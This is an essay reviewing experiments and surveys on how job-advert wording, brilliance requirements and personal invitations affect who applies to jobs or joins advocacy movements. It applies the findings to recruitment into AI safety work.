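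Even the evidence for the link with belonging is weaker than the evidence for the effect on interest. The experimenters assigned the advertisements at random, but they only measured feelings of belonging, at about the same time as interest. Somebody who dislikes the sound of a job may say both that she wouldn't apply and that she wouldn't fit in, without either causing the other. One of the belonging questions asked how well participants matched the requirements, so a person who had just read that the job needed a high IQ was partly rating her own IQ.

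In the largest experiment by Lourenco and colleagues, participants expected to belong less in the job that called for brilliance, by about a third of a standard deviation. Surprisingly, men and women did not differ significantly in this. The effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for how competitive the workplace sounded and how similar participants felt to the people there. The advertisement may therefore have made people picture a competitive workplace full of people unlike themselves. The researchers measured belonging with only two questions, and the answers to them did not agree very well.

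A Swiss study found a similar pattern among real students. Deiglmayr, Stern and Schubert (2019), in *Beliefs in “Brilliance” and Belonging Uncertainty in Male and Female STEM Students*, surveyed 1,291 first-year students in five departments at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university. Students who thought their subject required brilliance were slightly more likely to doubt that they belonged there, with a correlation of 0.19 for men and 0.18 for women. This belief explains less than 4% of the variation in doubt, and the causation may run the other way, since struggling students may decide that their subject requires brilliance.

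The same study did not reproduce the main result of the 2015 survey. Mathematics and physics students had the strongest brilliance beliefs, but their departments also had the most women, 25% and 19%, compared with 12% in mechanical engineering and computer science. Five departments at one university are too few to refute a pattern across 30 fields, and everyone in the sample had already chosen a demanding technical subject. But the result suggests that brilliance beliefs explain little of the variation in the share of women among technical subjects, from which AI safety recruits many of its researchers.

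Women in Zurich felt much less sure than men that they belonged. Their slightly stronger belief in brilliance accounted for only about 9% of that difference.

Gender is the most studied case, but the theory also applies to other groups. Bauer and colleagues report that students from poorer families in the United States, Britain and Germany felt more anxious than richer students when they imagined attending a university that prized brilliance. They also argue that places that prize brilliance are bad for everyone, because people compete to look clever and hesitate to ask questions or admit what they don't know. If so, talk of brilliance could also lead some men to leave a field after joining it. Most of the evidence for this is about competitive workplaces and classrooms in general.

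### How much of this applies to AI safety?

The advertisements in these experiments came close to claiming that the work requires a certain level of intelligence, much like a remark that alignment is work for a genius. "Talent-constrained" is a much vaguer claim that the field is short of talent, which readers might take to mean either inborn ability or simply staff. None of the experiments tested the word "talent", so they are better evidence about remarks on who is smart enough than about the slogan.

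The experiments also compared brilliance with dedication, without testing a plain advertisement that mentioned neither. Some of the difference may arise because women are attracted to workplaces that value dedication. A field that stopped asking for brilliance and just listed the required skills might therefore gain less than the experiments suggest. The participants were also considering an imaginary job, and people can say they would apply for one without having to do so. Experiments with real advertisements are a better guide to what applicants do.

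The effect on the total number of recruits depends on who hears the message. If an audience that is four-fifths men reacted like the people in the largest experiment, average interest would fall by about 0.23 standard deviations if the estimate for men is right, or by 0.10 if men don't really react. In either case, women would lose more interest than men, so a mostly male pool of applicants would become more male. The experiments can't show whether the people who lost interest were less able than the rest.

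Talk of brilliance may also influence the people who recommend candidates. Bauer and colleagues describe experiments in which American adults recommended fewer women than men for jobs that emphasised brilliance, but not for other jobs. AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations, so a woman who never sees an advertisement asking for brilliance might still miss the job because someone who saw it recommended somebody else.

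No one in these experiments had to decide whether to donate, sign a petition or vote for a candidate, so we can only guess how the findings apply to allies. The theory is about people who avoid places where they expect to do badly, and voters have no performance to worry about. It more plausibly applies to volunteers, who have to turn up, meet the people already there and wonder how they compare. If talk of brilliance discourages any potential allies of AI safety, it probably discourages more volunteers than donors.

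## Do stated requirements change who applies?

The experiments on brilliance mostly asked people about imaginary jobs. Other researchers have changed real advertisements, from employers outside AI safety, and counted the applications. They found that employers who drop requirements get more applicants, but not reliably better ones. Stating the required standard precisely seems to work better, at least for women who meet it.

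### Fewer requirements or clearer ones

From August to December 2018, Uber's careers website showed visitors one of two versions of its job advertisements, chosen at random. The experiment's public registration, *Job Credentials In the Labor Market* (Abraham, 2018), lists three kinds of change in the new version. The researchers deleted optional qualifications such as "PhD preferred", removed adjectives such as "excellent" before "coding skills", and reworded vague criteria such as "think like your enemy".

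Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein (2024) studied about 60,000 people who viewed advertisements for more than 600 corporate jobs. In *Words matter*, they report that shortening the lists of requirements raised applications by 7%, with similar increases from men and women. The shorter lists therefore did little to change the gender balance of applicants, although many employers shorten theirs for that purpose.

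The new version attracted additional men of every skill level, including the top, but among women it attracted less skilled applicants and lost some highly skilled ones. Very able women may take a demanding list as a sign that a job is worth their time, but that is a guess. The researchers made all three changes together, so the result can't show whether the optional qualifications, the adjectives or the vague criteria mattered most.

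Simply lowering the stated requirements may attract more applicants, but if the number of places stays the same, more people will be rejected. If the MATS fellowship had received 7% more applications for summer 2026, for example, it would have rejected about 154 more people.

Many employers believe that long lists of requirements discourage women. This belief comes from a popular claim that men apply when they meet 60% of the requirements and women only when they meet 100%. *Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022) traces this claim to an internal Hewlett Packard report that contained no figures to support it. For the paper, researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, tested the claim on 10,468 people who had recently looked for work or expected to soon.

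Participants read an advertisement for an invented job that required leadership, communication, teamwork, problem-solving and time management. They said how likely they were to apply, then answered 70 questions about what they had done at work. Among those likely to apply, men had 52.1% of the relevant experience on average and women had 55.7%. The gap is real but less than a tenth as large as the one in the popular claim. These percentages measure work experience, not the share of the advertisement's five requirements that participants met.

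The gap appeared only in the less experienced half of the sample, where men rated their own fit with the requirements higher than equally experienced women did. Nicks and colleagues could not tell whether those men overrated themselves or the women underrated themselves. Women rated themselves higher than men did when assessing each requirement separately, but lower when assessing their overall fit. The researchers suggest that employers state how many requirements a successful candidate could lack and ask applicants to consider each one separately.

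They also tested whether clearer requirements help. One version of the advertisement asked for "good leadership skills", while another described the experience in detail, such as having managed at least two people. Participants were more willing to apply to the vague version. But they didn't find the detailed version any clearer, perhaps because it was much longer and the job was so generic. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of clarity, although it suggests that people find it easier to see themselves as matching a vague description.

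### Saying where the bar is

Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni (2021), in *When to Apply?*, ran a better test of clarity on Upwork, a freelancing website. They invited 1,083 freelancers to apply for either an intermediate job paying $70 or an expert job paying $150, each lasting about an hour. All had displayed their score on a test of management or analytical skills, and just under a quarter had a score the researchers counted as good enough for the expert job.

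Everyone read that the expert job needed management expertise or experience in analytical thinking, shown by education, past work and test scores. The first group read only this. The second group also read that most successful applicants would probably score above a stated figure, and the third read that the employer invited people with that score to apply. The table compares the first group with the third.

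| Freelancers | Applied for the expert job after the vague description | Applied after an invitation that named a score |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women | 6% | 29% |
| Qualified men | 22% | 19% to 23% |
| All women | 12% | 9% |
| All men | 16% | 13% |

The invitation drew about a fifth fewer applications than the vague description, but more of them came from qualified people. The published rates imply that about half of the applicants were qualified after the invitation, compared with about a quarter after the vague description.

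The increase among qualified women, from 6% to 29%, is large, but each group had only about 33 of them, so it means roughly ten applications instead of two. Stating only the likely score raised their application rate by about 10 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the invitation rather than the information. "Qualified" meant only having a high enough test score, so the experiment can't show that people above the cutoff would have done better work than those below it.

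Coffman and colleagues think people decide whether to apply by comparing how good they believe they are with how good they believe they need to be. In a separate online experiment with 1,502 workers, women estimated a 39% chance of getting a promotion if they applied, and men estimated 48%. Most of the difference remained after the researchers controlled for workers' actual scores and the scores they believed they had. The women seemed to expect a higher standard, as well as rating their own performance lower than men rated theirs.

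Stating the requirements can correct people's mistaken beliefs about what a job demands, but not about their own ability. Someone who meets the requirements but thinks she doesn't will still not apply, and may be surer of that decision than before. Beth Barnes, who gave up on herself over a single bug, might have done the same after reading a clear advertisement.

Correcting people's expectations may not be enough to make them apply. Telling the online workers what score most employers wanted closed the gap in expectations between qualified men and women, but it didn't make qualified women noticeably more willing to apply. Coffman and colleagues suspected that some workers disliked having their pay depend on a stranger's decision, whatever their chances.

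In *Whether to Apply*, Coffman and Collis (2022) registered a follow-up in which participants completed a screening task and then chose between an expert job and a more basic one. *Vague language in job ads push women away, new research shows* (Women's Agenda) reports that the results resembled those from Upwork. The final paper, *Whether to Apply*, concludes that clearer requirements increase applications from qualified women, with mixed effects on men.

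The Upwork and Behavioural Insights results differ on which applicants show a gap between men and women. On Upwork, qualified women held back, whereas there was no gap in the more experienced half of the Behavioural Insights sample. The Upwork study is the closer comparison for a selective research fellowship because its participants made real decisions and the advanced job was harder to get. But the Behavioural Insights sample was about ten times as large and covered ordinary job-seekers better.

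### Does a demanding job attract better people?

Defenders of high requirements might hope that describing a difficult job honestly would attract able people who want a challenge. Delfino (2021) tested a similar idea in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, with a British organisation that recruits and trains social workers. Most social workers are women, and the organisation wanted to attract more men without lowering its standards.

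People who registered an interest in the job received an email inviting them to apply. Some emails said that 66% of workers in a past cohort had received commendable or excellent feedback on their dealings with families, and others said 89%. Both figures came from the organisation's records. Of the 5,417 candidates, 1,013 were men.

Of the men who saw the 89% figure, 52% applied. Men who saw the 66% figure were 7 percentage points more likely to apply, and those who did were also better candidates. Recruiters, who did not know which email anyone had received, offered jobs to 16% of the male applicants in the 66% group and about 10% in the 89% group. Over the next two years, the men hired from the 66% group scored about 9% higher in their assessments than those hired from the 89% group and were no more likely to leave.

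Delfino's surveys suggest why. When people read that 89% of workers did very well, those who thought themselves less able expected to do as well as anyone else, whereas people who read 66% expected ability to matter more. The higher figure seems to have attracted weaker candidates who thought they were very unlikely to fail.

The benefit of the 66% email is less clear against the organisation's ordinary email, which gave no figure. The application rate among men was about 5 points higher with the 66% email, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate of job offers was no higher, since it exceeded the 89% email's rate by 6 points with the 66% email and by 9 with the ordinary one. The advantage in later performance is also based on only 43 men hired across the whole experiment. The safer conclusion is that telling people almost everyone succeeds attracts unsuitable applicants.

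Women did not respond to the figures on average. The 66% email was also only mildly frank, since hearing that two-thirds of workers do very well is unlikely to put people off. Telling newcomers that only a few hundred people alive could do the work is much harsher. In one respect the email is more like the shortage claim, because it implies that a capable person can still make a difference. A recruiter could convey that there is still room for capable people without guessing at anybody's intelligence.

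### Ambition and commitment

AI safety employers want people who are both able and committed to the cause. An appeal to talented, ambitious people might attract those who want the career but don't care much about the cause.

Zambia's government had the same worry in 2010, when it created the post of community health assistant in remote areas. It wanted two workers for each of 167 communities. Volunteers and charity workers had done similar jobs, but the new assistants would be civil servants, who could be promoted and might train as nurses or doctors. The ministry's head of human resources asked whether people who saw themselves as civil servants would still feel connected to the community.

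Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly divided the 48 districts into two equal groups. Posters in one group stressed careers, with the chance to work with medical experts and move up to better jobs, while posters in the other stressed service to family and neighbours. Both posters listed the same required qualifications. According to IPA's *Recruiting and Motivating Community Health Workers in Zambia*, 1,585 people applied.

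On average, the career posters attracted applicants who were more able but less concerned with helping others. Among the most able applicants, however, those attracted by a career cared as much about the community as those attracted by service. Selection panels in both groups gave a lot of weight to ability, so the career districts ended up with more able workers who were equally committed.

Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to the applicants' other job options. A very able person can usually find better-paid work than a modest rural health job, so she is unlikely to apply unless she cares about the work. Someone with few other options may apply for the pay alone. The career posters attracted more people of both kinds, and the panels mostly chose the able people who cared about the work.

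All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences should reflect who had applied rather than what they had been promised. Workers from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. They also did not mainly use the job to move on to better ones. By 2019, only five of the original 307 assistants had applied for higher professional training, and retention was similar in the two groups.

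This is the best evidence in this section that ambition need not crowd out commitment, because the researchers measured the health of the people the recruits served. But the posters appealed to ambition and didn't mention being exceptional. The explanation also depends on the job being less attractive than an able person's alternatives. That may be true of a modestly paid post at an AI safety nonprofit, but it is doubtful for a safety job at a leading AI company, where the salary alone could attract people who don't care about safety.

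Other experiments on pay and motivation have had mixed results. Ashraf and colleagues cite Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), who found that higher salaries for government jobs attracted better-qualified people who were just as public-spirited. Deserranno (2019) found that expecting higher earnings discouraged public-spirited candidates from a charity job that combined selling with health promotion. In that study, workers who discovered they would earn less than they expected were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Overselling a job can lead employees to quit as well as discourage people from applying.

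### Tone matters less than content

Recruiters who worry about discouraging people often start by changing the tone of their advertisements. Some replace words associated with men, such as "assertive", with words associated with women, such as "cooperative". Emilio Castilla and Hye Jin Rho studied this practice in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*. They analysed almost 300,000 advertisements on a North American recruitment site and the enquiries that more than 485,000 job-seekers sent in response, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. Women were slightly more likely to respond to feminine wording, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

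Employers who choose feminine wording may differ in other ways, so Castilla and Rho also ran an experiment. According to WIA Report's *Study Finds That Altering Gender-Based Language in Job Postings Does Little to ...*, they showed 2,500 job-seekers a randomly assigned feminine, masculine or neutral version of the same advertisement. The wording did not significantly affect how likely women were to apply. Castilla thinks what people already know about an occupation or an employer may matter more.

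Similarly, Nicks and colleagues found that asking for a "natural leader" and a "very confident communicator" in a version of their advertisement didn't widen the gap between men and women. But participants barely noticed that this version was more masculine, so the test was weak.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which asking for a high IQ reduced women's interest. The word "assertive" affects an advertisement's tone, but a high IQ is a requirement that a reader may believe she doesn't meet. Softening the adjectives in an advertisement for an AI safety job would probably achieve little if it still implied that only exceptional people should apply.

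Pictures had little effect in Delfino's experiment either. Men were no more likely to apply when the email showed a male social worker instead of a female one. In a survey, the male photograph lowered people's estimate of the share of women among applicants only from about 74% to 68%. That is a much smaller change than Lourenco and colleagues made in their imaginary jobs, which may explain why the photograph did so little. But it had the unwanted effect of making women less likely to apply.

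Wording can still matter when it tells readers something new about an employer. In *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) worked with a Latin American technology job board that randomly replaced the usual masculine Spanish job titles, such as *ingeniero* (engineer), with neutral forms such as *ingeniera/o* in about half of its advertisements. Across 2,201 advertisements, the change had no effect on the share of applicants who were women.

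Neutral wording did have an effect where it was rare. When only about a fifth of similar advertisements posted that week used it, switching to it raised women's share of applicants by 3.9 percentage points, from a usual level of about 15%. In a second experiment, women in technology thought a firm using neutral wording was more likely to employ women and offer good work-life balance, but the wording didn't change how well they thought they met the requirements. Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that women treated the wording as a clue about the employer, and that it would stop being informative if everyone used it.

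The same may be true of encouraging phrases in AI safety. A fellowship that says it welcomes people from many backgrounds stands out if other fellowships ask for the best and brightest. If they all say it, applicants can't use the phrase to tell fellowships apart and have to look at whom each one accepts.

### More applicants or more suitable ones

Whether a recruiter should want more applicants depends on how well it can assess them and how much work that takes. Uber's shorter advertisements brought in strong men along with weaker candidates, which is useful to an employer that can tell them apart. The Upwork result would better suit a small organisation with no one free to read applications, because there were fewer applications and more qualified people among them. The organisation would also have fewer people to reject.

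There is promising but limited evidence that a clear standard deters fewer suitable people than vague talk of excellence. It comes mostly from women, and the strongest result came from combining a clear standard with an invitation. None of these experiments directly compared a precise requirement with a call for exceptional talent. Uber's researchers did remove words like "excellent", but they made many other changes at the same time.

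Clear requirements also help only if they are the right ones. Scores on the MATS coding test did not predict mentors' later ratings, so publishing a minimum score could turn away good researchers. The doctoral-programme standard was also clear, but 80,000 Hours soon relaxed it.

AI safety employers could more safely publish requirements they already apply. If a job needs detailed knowledge of AI risk, the employer can list the topics a candidate should be able to discuss. If it needs someone who can work unsupervised, the employer can ask for two years of running projects alone. Coffman and colleagues give the example of tenure decisions, for which many universities ask for little more than "scholarly excellence". The University of Houston's criteria for one such decision instead specify a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or chapters. A committee still has to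 judge their quality, but a candidate with only one article can tell that she falls short.

Publishing the number of applicants, as 80,000 Hours once proposed, may not deter people either. Coffman and colleagues cite a large field experiment by Gee (2018), in which showing job-seekers how many others had applied increased applications, more so from women than from men. Coffman and colleagues think the information helped by reducing uncertainty. A fellowship with a 3% acceptance rate might get a different response.

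### Applicants and allies

Applying for a job is a poor model for supporting a cause. Applicants have to guess whether an employer will choose them, and they waste time if they guess wrong, whereas donors and voters don't need to be chosen. Requirements for a research post shouldn't affect donors' or voters' decisions unless they read the requirements as a sign of who is welcome in the movement, and none of these experiments measured whether people read them that way.

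The result from Zambia also seems to apply differently to allies. The career posters did not reduce commitment because panels picked the most able applicants, who happened to care about helping others as much as anyone. A movement has no panel to choose its supporters, so if it appealed to ambition in the same way, they would be more like the average applicant the posters attracted, who cared less about helping others.

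Only 4.4% of people in the Zambian communities had the school certificates that the job required, so the requirements on both posters excluded almost everyone who read them. Residents who couldn't apply could still bring their children to be weighed and vaccinated, and more of them did so where the posters had stressed careers. This shows that people who don't qualify for a job may still respond to the work of those who do. Because the requirements were the same everywhere, the experiment can't show whether being excluded discouraged anyone.

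## What leads people to join advocacy movements?

Many people who support a cause never do anything for it. Those who take part usually know someone in the movement, and often that person invited them to join. Some join before they have formed opinions about the cause. AI safety may therefore lose more allies by never asking them for anything than by telling them they aren't clever enough. However, the evidence comes from other movements, and most of the researchers only compared participants with nonparticipants, which can't isolate the effect of a message.

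### Who went to Mississippi

In 1964, civil rights organisations recruited volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. The project, known as Freedom Summer, was dangerous. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers soon after it began.

In a 1986 article, the sociologist Doug McAdam used application forms from the Freedom Summer project to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but did not go. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. In his 1988 book *Freedom Summer*, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages* (2017), McAdam wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows, but that their ties to the project had put them in a better position to act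 on their commitment. Ties also distinguished the volunteers who were still politically active when he wrote the book from those who had stopped.

Commitment may still matter. Everyone in the comparison had applied to spend a summer in danger, so few can have been indifferent, and comparing them reveals little about what commitment does in the general population. McAdam argued that strong identification with a movement's values disposes people to take part, and that their contacts then draw them in. He also meant his model for risky or demanding activism. A friend's company probably matters more to somebody who might be arrested in Mississippi than to somebody signing a petition at home.

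Activists make friends through activism, so researchers who interview them afterwards can easily overstate the role of friendship in recruiting them. The Freedom Summer application forms partly avoid this problem because applicants filled them in before they left. But many applicants had already done civil rights work and presumably met other activists there. Their friendships and their decision to go may both reflect an enthusiasm for the cause that the forms didn't record.

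If ties matter this much, AI safety fellowships should worry about losing touch with the applicants they reject, who are keen but may know nobody in the field. Introducing them to a local group might keep more of them involved than a kinder rejection letter would.

### Who gets asked

Schussman and Soule (2005), in *Process and Protest*, used a survey of American citizens to compare three explanations of why some people protest: they have fewer commitments, such as a demanding job or young children; they care more about politics; or they belong to organisations, where they are likely to be asked to take part. They found that being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of protesting. Political interest and ties to organisations helped predict who was asked.

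Organisers tend to ask people who seem likely to agree, so asking can look effective even when it has no effect. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are keen on a cause, and that organisers ask 80 of them and 90 of the other 900 to join a protest. If half of the keen people and 2% of the rest would go whether or not anybody asked them, about 25% of the people who were asked will turn up, compared with 3% of the others. Schussman and Soule allowed for political interest and several other traits, which reduces this problem, but no survey measures keenness perfectly. People who went to a protest may also remember an invitation better than people who ignored one.

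*The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) describes a wide consensus that protest spreads mainly through personal contacts. People may copy friends they see protesting, or participants may ask them directly. Either way, the people already in a movement largely determine who hears about it. Somebody who works in AI safety and knows mostly programmers will mostly invite programmers, and will probably suggest a fellowship before a letter to a politician. A nurse outside these networks could go unasked for years, even if nobody in the movement has a low opinion of her.

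Beyerlein and Hipp's *A Two-Stage Model for a Two-Stage Process* distinguishes becoming willing to protest from actually protesting. An insulting remark about ability would mainly affect willingness, while a missing invitation would stop willing people from taking part. The two losses look the same from outside, but an apology or a change of tone would only help with the first.

### Does belief come first?

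For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*, the sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life histories of 82 American anti-abortion activists to test whether people become convinced of a cause before they look for a way to help. *The Accidental Activists*, Shields's review of the book, reports that only 13% were "self starters" who contacted an organisation because of their own strong convictions. One woman first went to a legislative hearing on abortion because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to.

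Many pro-life activists did not oppose abortion when they first got involved. The Climate Advocacy Lab, which offers Munson's research on them as a lesson for climate activists, reports that 23% were pro-choice at their first event and 20% were undecided. Shields describes the combined 43% as approximately half. In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson said that many people attend their first rally with friends, relatives or roommates without really knowing what it is about. He concluded that commitment often results from activism rather than causing it.

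Almost all the activists had joined at a turning point in their lives, such as a marriage, a new job, retirement or a death in the family, according to Daniel Cere's review of the book in *Commonweal*. People with strong anti-abortion views and settled lives rarely got involved. Cere thinks Munson got the early stage only half right, because a first event not only gives newcomers company but also encourages them to see themselves as members of the group, which Cere compares to a religious conversion.

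Munson's figures depend on what activists remembered about their earlier opinions, and converts may exaggerate how much their views changed. A sample of activists also leaves out everyone who attended one event and never came back, which may include most of the pro-choice visitors. The interviews show that people can join before they believe in the cause, but not how often attending an event leads someone to believe in it.

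If newcomers often arrive with a friend and no firm opinion, a humiliating conversation at a first AI safety event could easily drive them away, because they have no conviction to bring them back. Lawrence Chan kept going after a senior person told him he probably wasn't smart enough, but he had already been studying for the work for months. Cere writes that first contact with the anti-abortion movement seldom came through a poster or an advertising campaign. If slogans bring in few people, "talent-constrained" on a website may not drive many away either, and remarks made in person seem more likely to.

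The anti-abortion movement also offers people very different kinds of work. Munson found four branches: protest outside clinics, political campaigning, public education, and practical help for pregnant women. Activists in different branches rarely work together, and some disapprove of each other's methods. According to Cere, the vast majority are in the practical-help branch, which runs thousands of crisis-pregnancy centres and gets little attention from journalists or academics. Someone with no talent for lobbying can therefore do the same work as most members.

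### Why most people do nothing

Political scientists have also asked why people stay out of politics. The best-known answer comes from *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995). Earlier researchers knew that people with higher socioeconomic status (SES), measured by things like income and education, were more active, but had not explained why. Wikisum's *Brady, Verba, and Schlozman*, a set of old notes by graduate students, summarises three possible reasons for staying out: people can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them.

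The first reason people don't join is that they lack time, money or civic skills, such as the ability to write a letter to an official or speak at a meeting. Easier tasks require fewer of these resources. *Mind the Protest Gap*, which examines protest during hard economic times, reports that hardship made people more likely to join both demanding and easy forms of protest. The gap in participation between people with more and fewer resources grew for the demanding forms, but stayed the same or narrowed for the easy ones.

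People can have all three of these resources without being exceptionally intelligent. A retired teacher with free afternoons, some savings and long experience of parents' evenings has plenty of each. If she has done nothing about AI, she may not be interested, or nobody may have asked her. A recruiter who tells her that only a few hundred people could do useful work gives her another reason to do nothing, the belief that she can't help, and she may stop expecting to be asked. That belief is false if the field also needs letters and donations.

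The 2019 survey of effective altruists fits this account fairly well, since a lack of contacts and information seemed to hold back its less involved respondents. A movement can help such people by asking them to do something specific. But these respondents had at least heard of the movement and answered its survey. Among the wider public, lack of interest is probably a much more common reason for not getting involved.

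### Feeling useful and feeling included

Psychologists have studied the beliefs that go with taking part. They use the term "collective action" for things people do on behalf of a group or cause, such as protesting or signing a petition. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, combined results from 403 samples with a total of 123,707 people. They looked at four motives:

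- **identity**, a feeling of belonging to the group that is acting
- **efficacy**, a belief that action can make a difference
- **injustice**, a sense that something unfair is happening
- **morality**, a conviction that the issue is a matter of right and wrong

All four were associated with more collective action. The online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates what people intended or supported from what they did, though some of the behaviour was also self-reported.

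| Motive | Correlation with intentions or support | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The correlations with behaviour are modest. If both efficacy and activity followed a bell curve, about 58% of people with an above-average sense of efficacy would also be more active than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The figure for identity would be about 60%. Morality has the strongest correlation with behaviour, but that estimate comes from only ten results, so more data may change the ranking.

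Most of the studies were surveys, so taking part might increase people's sense of belonging just as easily as belonging leads them to take part. Only six of the 264 results on identity, and seven of the 216 on efficacy, came from studies that could show cause and effect. The average correlations in those studies were 0.39 for identity and 0.40 for efficacy, close to the averages for the rest but with wide margins of error. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* (2008), an earlier meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues, had already called such effects causal, which still seems a strong word for so few studies. Publication bias is less of a worry, because unpublished studies found a stronger link with identity than published ones did.

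If the links are causal, talk of aptitude could discourage people from taking part. A remark about a listener's intelligence can suggest both that she can't help and that she doesn't belong, weakening her sense of efficacy and her identification with the group. In Agostini and van Zomeren's statistical models, efficacy also mediates part of the relationship between identity and action, perhaps because people who feel part of a group have more faith in what it can do.

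Even a modest correlation could mean noticeably fewer activists for a movement. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who hear about a cause, 100 would normally do something for it. A remark then lowers everyone's sense of belonging by half a standard deviation, about as much as asking for brilliance lowered women's interest in an imaginary job. If the correlation of 0.30 is entirely causal, about 76 people will act instead of 100. The true loss could be much smaller, since nobody has measured how much talk of aptitude lowers anyone's sense of belonging to AI safety.

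The correlation for efficacy also calls for caution because researchers on collective action usually ask whether a group can succeed together, while "you can't help" is about one person. Someone who hears that a few brilliant researchers might make AI safe could become more confident in the movement but less confident that it needs her. The correlation doesn't show what she would do then.

Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, used repeated surveys of the same people in Germany. People were more likely to protest if they wanted what the protest aimed for and thought participation was important. Money and social pressure had little influence, which suggests that friends don't recruit people mainly by making it embarrassing to refuse. Friends may matter more because they pass on the time and place and offer to come along.

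Identity may work differently in AI safety. Much of the research concerns groups with a shared grievance, whose members belong whether or not activists like them. Dangerous AI would threaten almost everyone, so there is no distinct group of victims for supporters to identify with. Supporters who want to belong have to identify with the movement itself, and its current members strongly influence whether they do. But Agostini and van Zomeren also found that the four motives apply to people who act on behalf of others. Someone who thinks it is wrong for companies to risk human lives might protest even if the researchers she met were rude to her.

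### What the shortage claim offers other people

Sociologists call the way a movement presents its cause "framing". *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) says that a movement's message must name a problem and its cause, offer a remedy, and give people a reason to act. The first two create agreement, and the third moves people, in Benford and Snow's phrase, "from the balcony to the barricades". Ciurel (2018) quotes an earlier statement by the same two sociologists that agreeing on causes and solutions "does not automatically produce corrective action".

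When a recruiter warns people about dangerous AI and adds that the field is short of talented researchers, the message means different things to a capable programmer and to someone who can't do research.

| Task | What the programmer hears | What the other person hears |
|---|---|---|
| Name a problem | AI is dangerous and too few people are making it safe | The same |
| Offer a remedy | More research, perhaps by me | More research by other people |
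| Give a reason to act | My work could matter a great deal | Nothing |

The other person might think of donating, but "talent-constrained" discourages that too, because it implies that money isn't the problem. She has learned about a serious danger but been given no part in preventing it. A blood bank would discourage most of its donors in the same way if it announced only that it was short of one rare blood type.

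Recruiters can use a shortage to motivate people, as long as it is one those people could help to fill. For example, "We are short of people who will phone their representatives" gives almost any adult citizen a reason to act and something to do.

But that may require a different account of the problem. Benford and Snow report some evidence that a movement's diagnosis limits the remedies it can sensibly propose. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, the obvious remedy is research, which few people can do. Voters have a part in the remedy if the problem is that companies are moving too fast and the law is too weak, because the obvious response is then political. Both diagnoses can be true, but people in the field disagree about which matters more. Campaigners against nuclear weapons had similar disagreements in the 1980s, when some peace groups blamed the arms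 industry or capitalism and others blamed runaway technology, moral decline or the two superpowers.

Benford found that those campaigners gave four kinds of reason for acting: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and people had a duty to act. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less effective they themselves felt, so they compensated by talking more about duty. AI safety recruiters also stress severity and urgency, and a listener who is told that only exceptional people can help has even less reason to feel effective. An appeal to duty might still persuade her, but it could be cruel to tell people they must act while implying that nothing they do will matter.

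Framing theory is better at describing messages than at predicting their effects. Benford (1997), one of its founders, complained that the field still needed systematic empirical studies. Researchers can find a problem, a remedy and a reason to act in a successful movement's leaflets, but a failed movement's leaflets can contain the same elements, so finding them doesn't show that they drew people in. Advocacy groups can learn more by sending different appeals to randomly chosen people and counting how many respond to each.

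A movement can need specialists and still have work for everyone else. The American movement against the death penalty needs lawyers for its court cases, but people without legal training can help by writing to governors. Citing a 1996 study by Haines, Benford and Snow describe how the movement developed two wings. Litigators tried to save their clients one at a time, while abolitionists campaigned to end executions altogether. The two wings disagreed over methods but recognised that they needed each other.

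## What happens when an advocacy group changes its appeal?

Researchers have randomly varied what they told health campaigners, party canvassers, potential protesters and potential supporters of climate campaigns, then compared how many acted. Some of the largest effects came from appeals that treated people as individuals the group already knew. Telling people how many others were taking part sometimes increased participation and sometimes reduced it. Rewording a message often made little difference. None of the experiments below varied what the appeal implied about people's ability, so they test the argument about aptitude only indirectly.

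### Writing to people as individuals

*The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016), by the political scientist Hahrie Han, reports three experiments on whether people do more for an organisation that has a relationship with them. Han ran them with an American group campaigning for healthcare reform.

*Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes the first experiment, in which the group emailed its 3,750 members and asked them to sign a pledge. Of the members who received a standard appeal, 3.7% signed. Of those whose appeal also thanked them for sharing their thoughts with the group in the past, 8.9% signed. A third set saw their own words from an earlier survey, and 11.0% of them signed. If the three sets were equal in size, that is about 46, 111 and 138 signatures. Most of the gain came from reminding members that they had a history with the group. Quoting their own words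 added only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

In the second experiment, the group emailed new members to ask them to recruit three more people. According to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on how relationships improve mobilisation*, members were three times as likely to recruit others when the email mentioned that they had just joined.

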